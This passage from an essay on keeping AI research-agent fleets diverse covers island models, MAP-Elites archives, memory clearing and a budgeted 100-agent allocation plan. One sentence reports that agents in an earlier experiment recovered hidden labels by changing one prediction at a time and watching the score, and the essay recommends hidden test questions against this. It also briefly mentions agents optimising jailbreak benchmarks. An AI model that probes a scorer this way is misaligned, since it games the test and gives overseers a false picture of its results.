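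The agents did not communicate, so the early duplication presumably came from their common training and starting code, which isolation doesn't change. Isolation did allow their paths to diverge later, but it also removed any way to merge them.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that the value of communication varies by task. On one programming problem, agents that communicated were 13% ahead of parallel agents that did not, for the same spending. On another they were slightly behind. Progress still levelled off on both problems when agents communicated.

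Island models are a compromise between isolation and full sharing. They come from evolutionary computation, where a program improves a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the population into groups, called islands.
2. Let each island search alone for a fixed period.
3. Copy the best few solutions from each island to one or more others.
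4. Return to separate work, and repeat.

The links between islands matter in the same way as the links between Zollman's scientists. *TIDE* (2026) reports that earlier research on island models found a tradeoff between how fast good solutions spread and how much local diversity survives. Recent systems that use language models share solutions between islands in different ways. In *CUCo* (2026), each island starts from a different version of the program and sends its best solutions to randomly chosen islands. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has its own agent, which runs it for the whole search. The agent periodically sees the best programs from neighbouring islands and decides whether to use them.

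The exchange schedule determines how long a rival approach is protected. Suppose ten islands form a ring and each passes its best method to both neighbours every 12 hours. A method takes five exchanges, or 60 hours, to reach the farthest island. With an exchange every 24 hours, it takes 120 hours, the length of the April experiment. If every island sent its best method to all the others, each method would reach every island in the first exchange.

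Islands can still share some findings. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings during development: a keyword search, a search tool on a server, and a full copy in each agent's workspace. The full copy worked best because agents came across findings they would not have known to look for. A fleet could copy bug fixes and failed attempts to every agent immediately and hold back only the leaderboard and the best methods. The record of each failure should include its cause, or one agent's hasty conclusion could lead all of them to abandon a direction.

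Giving each island a different score to keep them apart can produce methods that don't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues assigned each of three eight-agent teams a different jailbreak benchmark to optimise. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the headroom on its own benchmark, depending on the team, but the winning methods produced almost no average improvement on the others. It is safer to give the islands different research directions and score them all on the same broad test.

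### Clearing an agent's memory

An agent can also get stuck because its own earlier reasoning influences each new plan. *Fork-and-Flush* tests a remedy in which the system, at set points in a run, makes four copies of the agent's files and starts a new agent on each. The new agents inherit the code but not the conversation. After a fixed amount of work, the system continues with the best-scoring copy and discards the other three.

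On 13 research and engineering tasks, each scored on a scale from 0 to 1, the method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run with the same compute and 0.54 for the best of four independent shorter runs. Each step also helped on its own in tests on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the conversation without copying the agent raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, copying without clearing raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

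About half of the compute went to copies that the system later discarded. This did not raise the cost of a run, which was between $60 and $1,000, because exploration replaced work that would mostly have refined a weak solution.

Clearing an agent's memory removes the correlation between its past and future ideas but does less to reduce the correlation between agents. The August agents began every round in a fresh session, yet most fleets still settled on one approach. *Fork-and-Flush* also keeps only the copy with the highest score at each selection, so it can abandon a slow but promising direction.

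### Keeping the best of each kind

A leaderboard ranks all methods together, so three versions of the leading approach can fill the top three places. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the best solution of each kind. A researcher first chooses the features that define the kinds and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better ways to rank documents, uses two features, a program's length and how much its text differs from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program scores higher than the one already there. The search can then develop any program in the grid, including those with low overall scores.

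Suppose a fleet has three self-training methods with PGRs of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, and one method based on the model's internals with a PGR of 0.30. A list of the best three contains only self-training methods. An archive with one cell per family keeps the best self-training method and the internals method, so agents can return to the latter later. The archive needs almost no storage, and its main drawback is the time agents spend developing the weaker entries.

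*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) says that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, uses MAP-Elites. *AgentDiscover* (2026) says that in such searches the language model only proposes candidates, inside a fixed loop that people designed.

Wen and colleagues object to this style of search because it treats each idea as a black box and ignores why an attempt failed. They accept that it can maintain diversity aggressively by giving extra weight to neglected directions with low scores. But if training breaks down because the learning rate is too high, the idea gets a terrible score, and the search may abandon the whole direction. An agent can read the training logs, correct the setting and run the idea again. Wen and colleagues would therefore rather improve the agents' judgement, which should also get better as models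 do.

The objection is right about choosing what to try next, but an archive is still useful because agents that diagnose failures well can still all prefer the leading direction. A fleet could store the best method of each kind and let its agents decide how to develop each one. *AgenticEvolve* comes close to this, since its agents run their own experiments and can read any program in the archive.

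The choice of cells matters more. Cells based on program length or text differences are easy to compute, but two programs in different cells may use the same method. For alignment research, it would be better to base cells on families of methods, and better still to group methods that fail on the same test questions.

An archive keeps whatever agents have already found from being lost when they all pursue the same score, but it can't preserve a direction that no agent has proposed. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) similarly found that better ways of choosing among solutions made results more consistent but did less to raise the best scores. This may be because the agents did not propose varied enough solutions.

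### Changing the agents themselves

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan et al., 2026) trains a model to explore more, whereas the methods above leave the model unchanged. "Night science" is a biologist's term for the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses. The model, based on Qwen3-8B, writes a research proposal in up to five steps. At each step it can search the literature, simulate a debate with a colleague, overturn an assumption, write or stop. For the first three actions, it also picks a level of creativity. For example, searches range from the proposal's own terms at the lowest level to distant fields at the highest.

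The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward finished proposals for being unlike earlier work, feasible and relevant. Early in training, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen action with a random one so that it would learn the value of unfamiliar actions.

They sorted the resulting proposals into seven research paradigms. Training raised the effective number of paradigms from 5.2 to 6.6 (from 0.738 to 0.943 of the maximum). Without the random replacements, it reached 5.9. The same kind of training reached 5.5 when the creativity levels changed only the temperature, so the model evidently learned something more useful than behaving more randomly.

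Each proposal answered a different grant title, so the measure covers variety across problems. A fleet of agents needs variety on a single problem, and a model that gave much the same answer whenever it saw a given title could still score well. The reward did not compare proposals with one another. Language models did most of the judging, and nobody carried out the proposals. The training could reduce the narrowing that ordinary post-training causes, and whoever controls the weights would only have to do it once, but every copy of the new model would still share the same new habits.

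Assigning a role to a model needs no training and costs almost nothing, but it changes only what the model emphasises. Ueda and colleagues told a model to propose ideas as, for example, a specialist in physics and AI. This raised the share of distinct ideas from 77% to 81%, a smaller gain than repeated self-criticism produced. When they gave the role to the critic instead, the share was 76%. An automatic judge also ranked the specialists' proposals slightly lower than ordinary ones, giving them 45% of the top ten places and ordinary proposals 55%.

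Using models from several developers is the only one of these methods that gives a fleet different weights immediately. The comparisons of models suggest that it should make the agents' ideas somewhat less similar, with a smaller effect on how similar their errors are. It may also mean paying more for some agents or accepting weaker ones.

### A reserve for directions that are behind

Even agents that start on diverse research directions will eventually move to whichever ones score best. A research group can prevent this by setting aside part of the budget for directions that currently score badly.

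Computer scientists study the underlying choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, which *Agora* (2026) gives as the classic formulation of exploration against exploitation. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play next. One standard rule picks the option with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average score of option *i* so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the gambler has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries. The second term is a bonus for options with little evidence.

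Suppose self-training has averaged 0.6 over 80 attempts and a rival 0.2 over ten. Their values are 0.94 and 1.15, so the rival gets the next attempt. If it keeps averaging 0.2, it gets seven attempts in a row before self-training has the higher value again. The rule never closes a direction permanently, because a neglected direction's bonus slowly grows.

The rule doesn't fit research very well. It assumes that each option has a fixed average, but agents learn from earlier attempts, and a research group cares about the best method rather than the average one. A fixed reserve is cruder but requires fewer assumptions.

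The parallelization penalty also means that a reserve takes less effort from the leading direction than its size suggests. Moving 20 of 100 agents off that direction removes 20% of its effective effort if λ is 1, 15% if λ is 0.75, and 11% if λ is 0.5. When λ is 0.5, 100 agents on one direction do as much as 10 would without a penalty, and 80 do as much as 8.9. The 20 that move do as much as 4.5 would, even if they all move to the same direction.

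The evidence for a reserve is indirect. In simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, fully connected groups did well on hard problems when scientists kept testing the option that looked worse. ByteDance's agents, by contrast, quickly dropped new lines of models that trailed more developed ones. A reserve helps only if the research group compares a newer line with what the leading one had achieved after the same amount of work.

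### An allocation for 100 agents

Suppose a research group can run 100 agents on weak-to-strong supervision for 90 hours each. At the April price of $22 per agent-hour, this costs $198,000. The plan below uses the ten named families from that experiment as starting directions, each described in one vague sentence. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Group | Hours 0–30 | Hours 30–60 | Hours 60–90 |
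|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded directions | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| Agents with no set direction | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Agents barred from the ten directions | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Reserve for directions that are behind | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Leading methods and combinations of them | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Checking results | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Each research direction starts with six agents, two on each of three models from different developers. Suppose the direction is sound, but each model has a 20% chance of misunderstanding it in a way that makes all its copies fail. If a model understands the direction, each of its copies has an independent 37.5% chance of getting a method to work within 30 hours. The chance that at least one agent succeeds would then be 75% with six copies of one model and 87% with two copies of each of three models, if the models misunderstand independently.

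The six agents working on each direction share everything. Agents on different directions share tools, bug fixes and explained failures, but not scores or leading methods until hour 30. The 15 agents with no set direction are there to test whether seeding is worth the effort. The 15 agents barred from the ten listed directions look for a new one. The checkers rerun good results and test them on other kinds of questions.

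At hours 30 and 60, the organisers decide which directions to merge or drop. In Akhbari's terms, these are changes that a controller makes to the system itself, such as retiring agents or joining branches. The organisers need hidden test questions that the agents can't submit answers to, because in April some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

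Two directions should **merge** when their best trained models make errors at least as similar as those of two runs of one method with different random seeds. If such reruns have an error agreement (κ) of 0.80, data filtering and confidence weighting (0.82) would merge, while data filtering and model internals (0.45) would stay separate. The merged direction keeps both sets of code and six of the twelve agents.

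**Drop** a direction to the reserve only when all of these hold:

1. Agents on at least two of the three models have produced a working method and tried to improve it.
2. The best score is behind the leader's, at the same number of agent-hours, by more than twice the usual difference between reruns.
3. The best score has risen by less than that usual difference over the last ten hours.
4. The checkers have read the logs and found no fault that an agent could easily fix.

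Suppose reruns usually differ by 0.05 and the leading direction has a PGR of 0.70. A direction at 0.62 then stays open, but one stuck at 0.45 moves to the reserve if it also meets the other conditions. A direction without a working method keeps its agents because it has not been tested yet.

Suppose that at hour 30 two pairs of directions merge and three other directions are dropped. The mergers free twelve agents. Each dropped direction keeps two of its six agents in the reserve, which frees another twelve. The five open directions keep six agents each, and the 24 free agents join the two leading directions, which brings the total across all five to 54.

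At hour 60, the organisers apply the rules again and then open all results to everyone. Sixty agents improve and combine the leading methods, twenty work in twos and threes on everything that is behind, and twenty check the likely winners. The reserve uses 780 of the 9,000 agent-hours over the whole run, or about $17,000. It guards against dropping a sound direction too early, a mistake that is quite likely. If two of the ten directions are sound and each has an 87% chance of showing it by hour 30, there is a 25% chance that at least one looks like a failure at that point.

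People would have to review the decisions. At $150 an hour, spending two hours on each of the ten directions at hour 30 would cost $3,000, which is small compared with the price of the run.

A fuzzy task has no hidden answers, so judges would have to decide which directions to drop. The organisers could drop a direction only if two judges both reject it. If each judge wrongly rejects a sound direction 20% of the time, two independent judges would both reject it 4% of the time. That rate would rise to 13% if the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models.
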